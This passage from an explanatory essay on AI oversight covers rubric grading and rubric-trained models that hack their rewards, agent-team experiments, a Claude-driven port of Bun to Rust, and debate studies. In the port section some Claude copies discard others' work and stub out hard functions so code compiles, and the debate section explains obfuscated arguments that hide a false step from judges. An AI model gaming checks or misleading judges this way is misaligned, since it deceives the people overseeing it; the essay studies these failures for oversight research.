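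The results branch scores 25%, so the root scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%. This is a reasonable measure of how much work the agent completed, but it is badly misleading about whether the agent replicated the paper, because the one failed leaf covered the paper's main result.

A leaf's share of the total is the product of its own share and those of the nodes above it, so it shrinks quickly in a deep tree. If each share is one half, a leaf five levels down counts for about 3% of the total.

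The advantage of giving each criterion a small share of the score is that one wrong verdict changes the average only slightly. If the judge wrongly fails the side experiments, the score drops by ten points, whereas a single wrong verdict under the "and" rule of a formal proof would reduce it to zero. Independent errors also tend to average out over many criteria, although correlated errors do not, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out. But a real failure on a leaf also changes the average only slightly, because the calculation is the same whether the judge made a mistake or the work is bad.

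One remedy is to treat some criteria as essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but sets the score to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The failed replication would then score zero, as it should. But a single mistake by the judge can again make the whole grade wrong, as with the contract's 40 clauses. If there are five essential criteria and the judge independently fails each one by mistake 10% of the time, about 41% of good answers will score zero.

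Real rubrics often spread their weight thinly. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria, and the heaviest, the accuracy of the final calculation, carries at most 10.36% of the weight. A spreadsheet with the wrong final figure could in principle score almost 90%, though the mistake would probably affect other criteria too. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), AI agents analysed biological data and gave a final answer that a program could check. Attempts with a wrong final answer averaged 45.8% on the rubric, and those with a right one averaged 72.2%. The four AI judges agreed closely, so inconsistent grading does not explain the high marks for failed attempts.

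Better weights may not help much in ordinary cases. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only how they were combined. Neither weighting the criteria nor arranging them in a tree consistently improved on a flat list, and the choice of criteria mattered more. This result is plausible if good answers usually do well on most criteria and bad answers do poorly on most, because almost any weights will then rank them correctly. Weights matter when an answer does well on everything except the essential point. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of an answer that names the wrong capital of France but outscores the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

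### Training on the rubric

A grader who uses a rubric once may misjudge a few pieces of work, but if developers use the rubric's scores as a training reward, any weakness in it can affect everything the model learns to write.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this with a small open model on medical and scientific questions. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient whose blood was dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. Another model turned the reference answer into seven criteria, including the correct calculation, the safe dose and an explanation of why the first dose should be smaller. An answer that calculated 780 correctly but recommended giving all of it would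 fail on safety. It could still earn about a third of the total reward, for the calculation and for using the patient's data, under the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for a weighted sum.

They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10, which worked better than the weighted sum. The table shows how models trained in different ways scored on part of HealthBench, a 2025 test that grades answers in medical conversations against criteria that doctors wrote.

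| What the judge saw during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| The answer and a rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The answer and a rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The answer and a rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. Since HealthBench uses rubrics, it may favour models trained on them. But in a separate experiment, training with rubrics improved scores on multiple-choice science questions by up to a relative 7%, and a model cannot choose the right option just by covering more criteria. The weights again made little difference. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the HealthBench score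 from 37.2% to 38.8%.

Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a medical model's answers before and after training. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same panel without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while getting worse at what the reward was supposed to measure. The training judge was strong, so the main problem was what the rubric left out. A model can mention everything in the rubric while becoming less precise, less relevant and more long-winded. Leike and colleagues had warned of such gaps in 2018.

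*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in other medical models. Judges from two model families, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of comparisons in one case and nearly all in the other. These judges can be wrong, but performance also declined on doctors' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. After training, a model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that question.

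Weak judging made the problem worse. Before training, on about a quarter of the doctors' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed an answer that a judge from another family failed. After training, this happened on nearly half. The model had apparently learned both what the criteria required and what its judge would accept. A stronger judge can reduce these false passes, but it can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers.

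The total score can also hide a decline on criteria that the rubric covers. When Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, broke rubric scores into separate dimensions of quality, they found that some fell as the total rose. Training favoured the dimensions with the most criteria. To address this, they compare answers within each dimension separately and look for missing dimensions in the overall preferences of a judge who is not using the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at every training step, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. Hiding criteria makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list, but does not add criteria that the rubric lacks.

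### When the engineering passes and the research fails

PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate finished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked each paper's authors to review the agents' work. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

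The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled two complete papers. The authors still rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

The first question was whether adjusting an AI model's internal weights can control its personality traits. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the original authors, objected that the agent had picked five traits by hand without a good reason. The agent mainly measured a trait by how often the model used words typical of it, which was partly circular because the model had been trained on text full of such words. Africa also could not see what the method was good for, since according to the paper it was no better than an existing one under fair conditions.

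For the second paper, the agent had to design an alarm that detects when a certain kind of model has become inaccurate on new data, using information from inside the model. It tried a handful of internal signals, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this conclusion "a huge leap" and said that it invalidated one of the paper's main contributions. He considered the agent's alternative method, which did not use the model's internals, a copy of earlier work. He praised the paper's honesty about its limitations, but the paper still scored poorly.

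Some of these objections would fit into a rubric. A judge could read one section to check whether the paper gives a reason for its choice of traits, and a judge who knew the literature could check whether the alarm was new. Others are harder to turn into useful criteria. "The conclusions follow from the evidence" belongs in any rubric for research, but checking it requires understanding the whole paper, which is hardly easier than answering the original question. "The paper does not conclude from a few failed signals that none can work" is much easier to check, but nobody would think to write it before seeing the paper. Starace and colleagues could write thousands of specific criteria because the research was finished and its authors knew which results mattered. Open-ended research and much of safety research are fuzzy tasks, without clear criteria of success.

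Kirgis and colleagues had also told the agents to consult AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults. One reviewer of the first paper said that the agent had hand-picked the traits, and one reviewer of the second said that six failed signals did not rule out others. But the reviewers listed these fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Such changes can answer each criticism separately and still leave a paper with little to report. The agents had most of the right criteria but did not recognise that one or two of them were reasons to start again.

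The AI reviews didn't give a reliable overall verdict either. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but it usually gave a "weak reject", which was milder than the human experts' verdicts. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so one weak model does not explain the result, though newer models may do better. Both papers also failed at least one part of the assessment because they exceeded the conference's page limit. Even a simple rubric would have caught this, but shortening the papers would not have made the research worth publishing.

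### Separate ratings before an overall judgement

People making a complex judgement face a similar choice between scoring the parts and trusting an overall impression. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, recommend doing both in a fixed order. Managers considering an acquisition, for example, would first assess several factors separately and only then form an overall view. The idea comes from research on hiring, where interviewers rate a candidate's traits separately before judging the candidate as a whole. In an interview reported by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said the purpose was "basically to delay intuition". Delaying it gives an early impression less chance to colour the separate ratings, but still lets the person respond to something that no fixed formula would capture.

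Gunjal and colleagues' more successful method resembles this, since the judge considered a list of criteria and then gave an overall score. But the judge did not first commit to a rating for each criterion, so the experiment did not test the order that Kahneman and colleagues recommend. Their article is about business decisions, so it is at most indirect evidence about judging research.

Overall judgements of research are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, according to Kirgis and colleagues. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that differences between the people rating published papers explained much more of the variation in ratings than differences between the papers did. Some raters were stricter than others, and raters gave different weight to the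 same qualities. A fixed weighted average removes the disagreement over weights from the score by applying one set to every paper, but somebody still has to choose that set. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same 20 papers would have been just as valid.

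## Programming problems divided among people and among AI agents

A rubric divides the judging of finished work, while amplification also divides the work itself. Programming is a convenient way to test whether people or AI agents can split a thinking task among themselves, because a computer can check the result.

### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems to be solved by writing a program. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes the experiment. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, each player had ten minutes, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. The first player saw only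 the problem, and later players continued from whatever notes and code the earlier ones had left.

Ten minutes was rarely enough to understand a problem and make progress on it, so someone had to separate out pieces that a newcomer could finish. Ought wrote in its *Progress update* (2018) that it wanted to see how people would split problems if the software did not require a tree of questions and answers.

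The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, or an average of 72 minutes per problem, which might have been enough for one person to solve most of them alone. But they spread this time unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans did not make a rigorous comparison, and concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient when working in relay.

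The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. Their program recorded which digits a number had used, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The bug was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program within ten minutes.

The relay worked better when a player left the next one a small, well-defined task. One player recalled a problem that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write without understanding the rest. On other problems, the same player opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading. Players began to label their notes and strike out dead ends so that others would know what to skip. On one problem, several players used their turns to tidy the notes.

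John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, later passed on a harsher account from a participant. Players reportedly spent their turns catching up and repeated each other's work, until one person, supposedly usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans also describe messy notes, but they don't mention a lone solver, and they give one example in which players quickly built on each other's work to reach the answer. Players solved only four problems, so a lone solver can have been responsible for only a few solutions.

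Goldhaber, who led the project, did not find the result very informative, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault. Players could also see everything earlier players had written, so the relay did not test a tree in which each worker sees only one part.

### Wentworth's argument

In 2022, Wentworth cited the relay in a broader argument against supervision by decomposition. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided rant and said that his considered views were usually kinder. It has four premises.

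1. Companies show that people are bad at splitting thinking tasks.
2. People in a tree, or models that imitate them, will be just as bad at it.
3. Supervision by decomposition needs nearly every problem it meets to split.
4. A single problem that does not split can spoil the tree.

Wentworth supports the first premise by arguing that it is hard to combine two people's knowledge. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects them to write a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law would write alone. He had seen the same thing with product designers and engineers. Companies would profit greatly from a general solution, and he thinks they still don't have one.

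An engineer who joined the discussion explained why such teams struggle. Ten people designing a device have to keep explaining things to each other, because a fault in one part is often best fixed in another. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a specialist who sees only the laser can find the fault but can't tell that the algorithm should change. A problem with a chip may disappear once someone realises that the team slightly misunderstood the customer's requirements. The engineer expected such a project to collapse if a hundred people replaced the ten and each spent a tenth of the time on it.

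Wentworth accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide up production well, and that a hundred people can get more done than one. He doubts that a hundred people can get more done than one on every problem when none of them does a large share of the thinking.

The last two premises explain why a few failures would matter. Making AI safe involves many problems, each containing further problems. Even if nearly all of them split well, at least one probably won't, just as a model that is nearly always right will probably make a mistake somewhere in a very long puzzle. But the fourth premise holds only if one bad branch can ruin the whole result under the recombination rule.

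Wentworth's examples, like the relay, also involve doing a task, whereas Ought's later experiment with film reviews involved judging one. People's skill at splitting tasks matters less in a debate, where the AI systems decide how to split the task. Wentworth dismisses debate too, but mostly by comparing it to an extremely long jury trial.

### Persuasive errors moving up a tree

Wentworth also described how a tree could go wrong even if everyone in it meant well. Someone far down in HCH, the endless hierarchy of people that amplification approximates, might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument for this is persuasive enough, each person above passes it on, and being true helps it spread only to the extent that true arguments are easier to believe.

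A larger tree makes the problem worse. Suppose everyone has ten helpers and there are six levels below the root, so the lowest level has a million people. If one in 10,000 of them sends up such a message, there are 100 messages. Suppose 90 are moderately persuasive, so that each reader passes them on half the time, and ten are so persuasive that each reader passes them on 90% of the time. On average, one or two of the 90 and about five of the ten get past all six readers. The very persuasive messages therefore go from a tenth of those sent to about four fifths of those that reach the top.

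Voting on each step would not remove these messages if the voters were copies of one person, because an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others. Evidence from outside the tree would help more, since an experiment can refute a persuasive claim. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a society of copies of himself if they could run experiments. These are all predictions, and the relay was far too small to test them.

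### Would copies do better than colleagues?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected to the second premise. In economic theory, organisations are inefficient mostly because people have different interests. Copies of one person would share their interests, so HCH might avoid much of what goes wrong in companies. The copies would also work for free, so they could spend a great deal of time on careful explanation. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth had not shown why shared interests and unlimited free labour would be insufficient.

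Wentworth replied that people also coordinate badly because they lack information. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who largely shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant gave the example of a shared house early in the pandemic, where the housemates often spent hours a week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that everyone would calculate the infection risk they had taken and pay the house for it, which greatly reduced the need to negotiate. The housemates already trusted each other to be honest, so the payments helped mainly by showing everyone how much a risk would affect the others.

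Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, predicted before anyone played that the relay would go badly. He guessed that one hard problem would take over 1,500 players unless one of them could solve it in a single turn. On an easier problem, he thought the fifth player might well ignore the first four and work out the answer. Because Shah expected this result and still had hopes for decomposition, the relay's failure gives little reason to prefer Wentworth's view to his. He also recalled that Ought had deliberately chosen very hard tests, where success would have been strong evidence and failure much weaker evidence.

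Shah was hopeful partly because copies can share elaborate protocols. A company has to teach its procedures to each new employee, so the effort grows with the number of people. With copies of one model, developers need to work out a procedure only once, so they can use a much more sophisticated one. Wentworth agreed, but replied that if success depends on protocols, they should be central to the proposals and people should test them now. Shah also pointed out that a tree of copies could be vastly larger than any human organisation. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and Shah agreed that size helps only if a small team of copies can beat a single copy.

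### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can now test that condition directly, because AI agents can be copies of one model and have no careers to protect. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

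The researchers organised the teams in four ways. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system joined their results without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent handed out the work, checked the results and combined them. In decentralised teams, the agents discussed the task to reach a consensus. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some discussion. The table shows how much more or less often two kinds of team succeeded than a single agent.

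| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read news about regulation, another could study a company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on the company's operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these things in turn and did not get far enough with any of them.

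In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent on these tasks, by 39% to 70%.

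The agents had no conflicting interests and still did worse on the Minecraft tasks, because they duplicated work and spent their effort on communication, much as the relay players had. In the dispute between Dai and Wentworth, this supports Wentworth's view that conflicting interests are not the whole problem. But the agents had a fixed budget, and every message used some of it, so their results cannot show what the unlimited free labour Dai imagined would achieve.

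It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks will split well. Kim and colleagues gave each set of tasks a complexity score based partly on how far later steps depend on earlier ones. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and Minecraft 0.42, though teams did much better on the first and much worse on the second. The researchers attribute the difference to how well the tasks split, but they based this partly on records of what the agents had done. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best form of organisation in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but those cases came from the same six sets of tasks.

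Dependent steps may not be the only reason for the losses in Minecraft. Teams generally helped less once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and in Minecraft a single agent succeeded 57% of the time. The evidence for this threshold is uncertain, because the statistical term behind it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

### How errors multiplied

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams multiplied errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work. They do not show how much more often the teams failed.

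| Organisation | Estimated error factor | Tasks failed | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 44.3 |

Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and the other teams failed about as often as a single agent. The error factor on its own did not significantly predict success once the researchers allowed for other differences between the teams.

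The types of error suggest why checking helps. Single agents lost track of something they had already established in 16–25% of cases. This fell to 8% with a coordinator but stayed at 24% in independent teams. More communication also created new errors, as agents misread messages or got in each other's way in 12% of cases in hybrid teams, compared with 2% in centralised ones.

These were small teams of 2025 models, with only 20 tasks each for software and the command line. In a further test with up to nine agents, one older Google model did best with seven, and a stronger one gained little from a coordinator in teams of more than five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when teams built web applications, each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. The amount of text processed reflects cost, not the quality of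 the applications.

### A million lines in eleven days

None of these teams had a protocol as elaborate as Shah had in mind. A software project in May 2026 came closer, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the translation took eleven days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Sumner is not a neutral source, since Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and he works there.

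Much of the problem was already divided up in the original program, which had over 535,000 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner kept its design, so each copy could translate a file by following the original. A copy needed to know what the Zig code did and how to express that in Rust, but not why Bun worked as it did.

Some decisions still depended on several files. Before the translation, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the results. Other copies of Claude then traced how long the program needed each piece of data in memory, which can depend on code in many places, and put the answers in a table that every translator could consult. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before using it on the rest.

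For every copy that wrote code, two others looked for mistakes. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection and then freed the memory the connection was using. The library would not finish closing the connection until later, so it would have used the freed memory and then tried to free it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer that saw only the change and was told to assume it was wrong found the problem.

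The compiler and the tests checked the work without relying on Claude's judgement. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which Sumner's system sorted by file and divided among the copies. Bun also had about 60,000 tests, written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on all platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

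The relay's players had no check like this on their intermediate steps. They could use Project Euler to check a final answer, but not to find which line of a program was wrong. Bun's failed tests gave the copies a long list of specific faults to investigate. A newcomer to a program can use good tests to find where to start, although the tests will not catch every bug.

Even so, within minutes of starting on all the files, some copies ran commands that set aside or discarded others' unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, some copies replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the copies stopped doing this within a few hours. He could not read a million new lines closely, so he compared many files himself, checked that the reviewers were catching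 real differences, and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

The translation introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One such fault involved an assertion, which checks that something is true while a program runs. In Zig, the code inside Bun's assertions always ran, but the Rust equivalent leaves it out of the version that users receive. This assertion also added a file to a list that Bun needed for live updates, so live updates broke in some projects. A reviewer who compares the two lines can easily miss the mistake, which is to assume that they mean the same thing.

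In another file, Claude used a temporary value and left a note that a later phase would supply the proper one. No later phase did, and the number of file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

The new version went into wide use despite these faults. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun.

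The port shows that many copies of a model can share a very large thinking task if they have a good protocol and a reliable way to check the results. This supports Shah's reply to Wentworth, but it is weak evidence about whether copies could have designed Bun in the first place. Sumner wrote the first version himself over about a year. He kept that design fixed during the port, which avoided most of the difficulty the engineer had described, because nobody had to fix one part by redesigning another. The main exception was his decision to divide the program into about 100 units that could be compiled separately. Some units had circular dependencies, and no copy could fix those by looking at one file. Sumner had to run a separate process to work out where in the whole program the affected code belonged before the copies could resume work on their own parts.

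## Physics questions argued by two debaters

Sumner had to plan how the copies of Claude would divide up Bun's code, but in a debate, the two AI systems decide how to divide the question. Because they are opponents, each has a reason to lead the judge to the part where the other is wrong. Irving and colleagues hoped this would let a judge settle questions far too large for anyone to examine in full. When researchers tried debate on physics questions with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw neither side could locate.

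### One path through a very large tree

The hope rests on a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A modest amount can be enough for a very long computation because the computer can reuse it. For example, if a board game always ends within 100 moves, a computer can find out whether the first player can force a win by trying every possible game in turn, storing little more than the current one. The memory it needs grows only with the length of a single game, even though the number of possible games may be astronomical.

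Two perfect players can give a judge the answer much faster by playing one game. If the first player can force a win, she will, so the judge only has to check that the moves were legal and see who won. Mathematicians had already shown that every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a game. One side can force a win if it has a move such that, whatever the reply, it has a further move, and so on, until a simple check comes out in its favour. Irving and colleagues treat a debate as a game of this kind.

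A long calculation also fits this pattern. Alice and Bob can halve it repeatedly, as they halved the range of primes below a billion, until they disagree about a single step that the judge can work out.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing programs chose which pixels to reveal. The programs could choose a misleading pixel but not misreport its colour.

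In all these cases, Bob has to know where Alice went wrong. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can redo any part of her calculation and find the error.

### Ice, air bubbles and evasive answers

A team at OpenAI began testing debate on people in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how two people who understood a physics problem debated it before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one by any means that worked. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require more understanding than calculation. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube melts, given that the ice contains a large air bubble. (The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble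 weighs almost nothing.) The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

The first debates had few rules, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them could not reliably tell who was right. Dishonest debaters avoided the weak points in their arguments. When an honest debater asked a dishonest opponent to imagine ice of uneven density, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. The judge soon lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

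The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims and objected to the other's claims, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last round, which was supposed to be about a claim narrow enough for a layperson to judge.

A dishonest debater could still waste time by steering the debate towards irrelevant claims, so a later version of the rules deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next claim. Elizabeth Barnes, who led the work with Paul Christiano, explained the reason in a podcast interview with Filan (2021). An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can accept the deductions because she will win the points back when she reaches it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument loses points every time and can't recover them, because there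 is no flaw to find.

Another trick depended on ambiguity. In one debate about icebergs, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice with its air bubble in another. Each part seemed reasonable on its own, and the judge saw only one of them. The team responded with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved just after the ambiguous statement. That copy does not know which meaning will be convenient later, so it has to commit to one or risk contradicting the other copies. Because people cannot be copied, the team proposed questioning a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

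A dishonest debater could also make several true claims that together suggested something false, as in the reordered stories about Amy and Mike. The honest debater then had no false claim to attack. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe adding a question to every round about which main answer is better, given everything both sides have just said. If the claims are true but the conclusion doesn't follow, the honest debater can choose to argue about that question.

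For uncertain claims, the team scored the debaters on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the true outcome. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the true outcome the higher probability simply won, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points 98% of the time and loses about 5.3 points the other 2%, so exaggerating loses points on average.

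### A flaw that neither debater can find

These rules still relied on the honest debater being able to find the flaw. The judge had to accept any argument in which nobody could point to a mistake. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

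They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two primes. The primes are extremely hard to find, but a quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says that it does, and gives the result of the test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it does not, picks a number X, and makes two claims:

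1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The second range should stop at the square root of RSA-2048 so that exactly one claim is false, since only the smaller of the two primes is below that. The dishonest debater picks X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be the false one.

The honest debater knows that one claim is false but can't say which. When Alice and Bob argued about the number of primes below a billion, Bob could find the false half-count by counting the primes in each half. Here, a debater who could always identify the false claim would halve the range in every round and find the factor after about a thousand rounds, so finding the flaw is as hard as factoring the number.

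The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's complaint and insist that the proof of the test contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this to work, because the honest debater could explain that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so if nobody finds a mistake, there probably isn't one. They worry about arguments where the judge can't tell how hard a mistake would be to find.

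### Hiding one false statement among a thousand

Such an argument is easy to construct in logic. Let F be a false statement that the dishonest debater has to defend. He picks a statement A that seems 50% likely to both debaters, and claims A and "A implies F". The second claim is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of his two claims is false, but neither debater knows which.

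The debater can't keep splitting claims by defending each claim A with a new statement B and "B implies A". B might be false even though A is true, which would give his opponent a second flaw to find. Barnes and Christiano avoid this by defending any claim S with "B implies S" and "(B implies S) implies S".

| S | B | "B implies S" | "(B implies S) implies S" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | True |
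| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

A true claim splits into two true claims, while a false claim splits into one true and one false, and B determines which is false. The debater picks a new 50% statement for every split, so after d levels a false claim has 2ᵈ leaves, and exactly one of them, equally likely to be any, is false. At ten levels, a judge who checks one of the 1,024 leaves at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 922 different leaves for a 90% chance. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each leaf is about 99.9% likely to be true.

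The dishonest debater's method is looser for physics questions. He looks for a claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and is about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest physicist would say and be substantial enough to support his answer. He argues that the claim is true and that his answer follows from it, then defends both points in the same way. After enough rounds, either he is defending something true or he has collected so many useful false claims that he can easily support the wrong answer.

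Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. In their examples, it was unclear at every early fork which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it short of looking at every claim.

### Why an honest argument looks the same

A judge could defeat obfuscated arguments by rejecting every long argument, but would then also reject honest arguments that need to be long. Suppose an honest debater gives an argument with 1,024 steps, all true and necessary, and her opponent says that one step must be wrong but can't say which. The judge hears the same exchange when the argument is obfuscated, with one false step that the honest debater can't find. Checking a random step hardly helps, because it will be true every time in the honest argument and 1,023 times out of 1,024 in the obfuscated one.

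In one of the physics debates, the honest argument already had about 30 claims with less than half of its tree written out. The largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom of the tree was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

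The opponent's failure to find a flaw would be good evidence that an argument is sound if the judge knew the opponent would have found any that existed, but somebody has to convince the judge of that too. One reader suggested holding a debate about whether an argument was suspicious in this way. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may be only a feeling, gained from solving many problems, that an approach makes things messy. Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. In that case, a model trained to imitate the judge could simply check every step.

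An argument can also be safe if its conclusion stays right unless many of its steps are wrong, because a random check then has a good chance of finding a wrong step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) builds on this kind of stability. For other arguments, Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only realistic computing power, a judge can trust only what a debater could prove in an argument of manageable length, which covers far less than the original promise of PSPACE.

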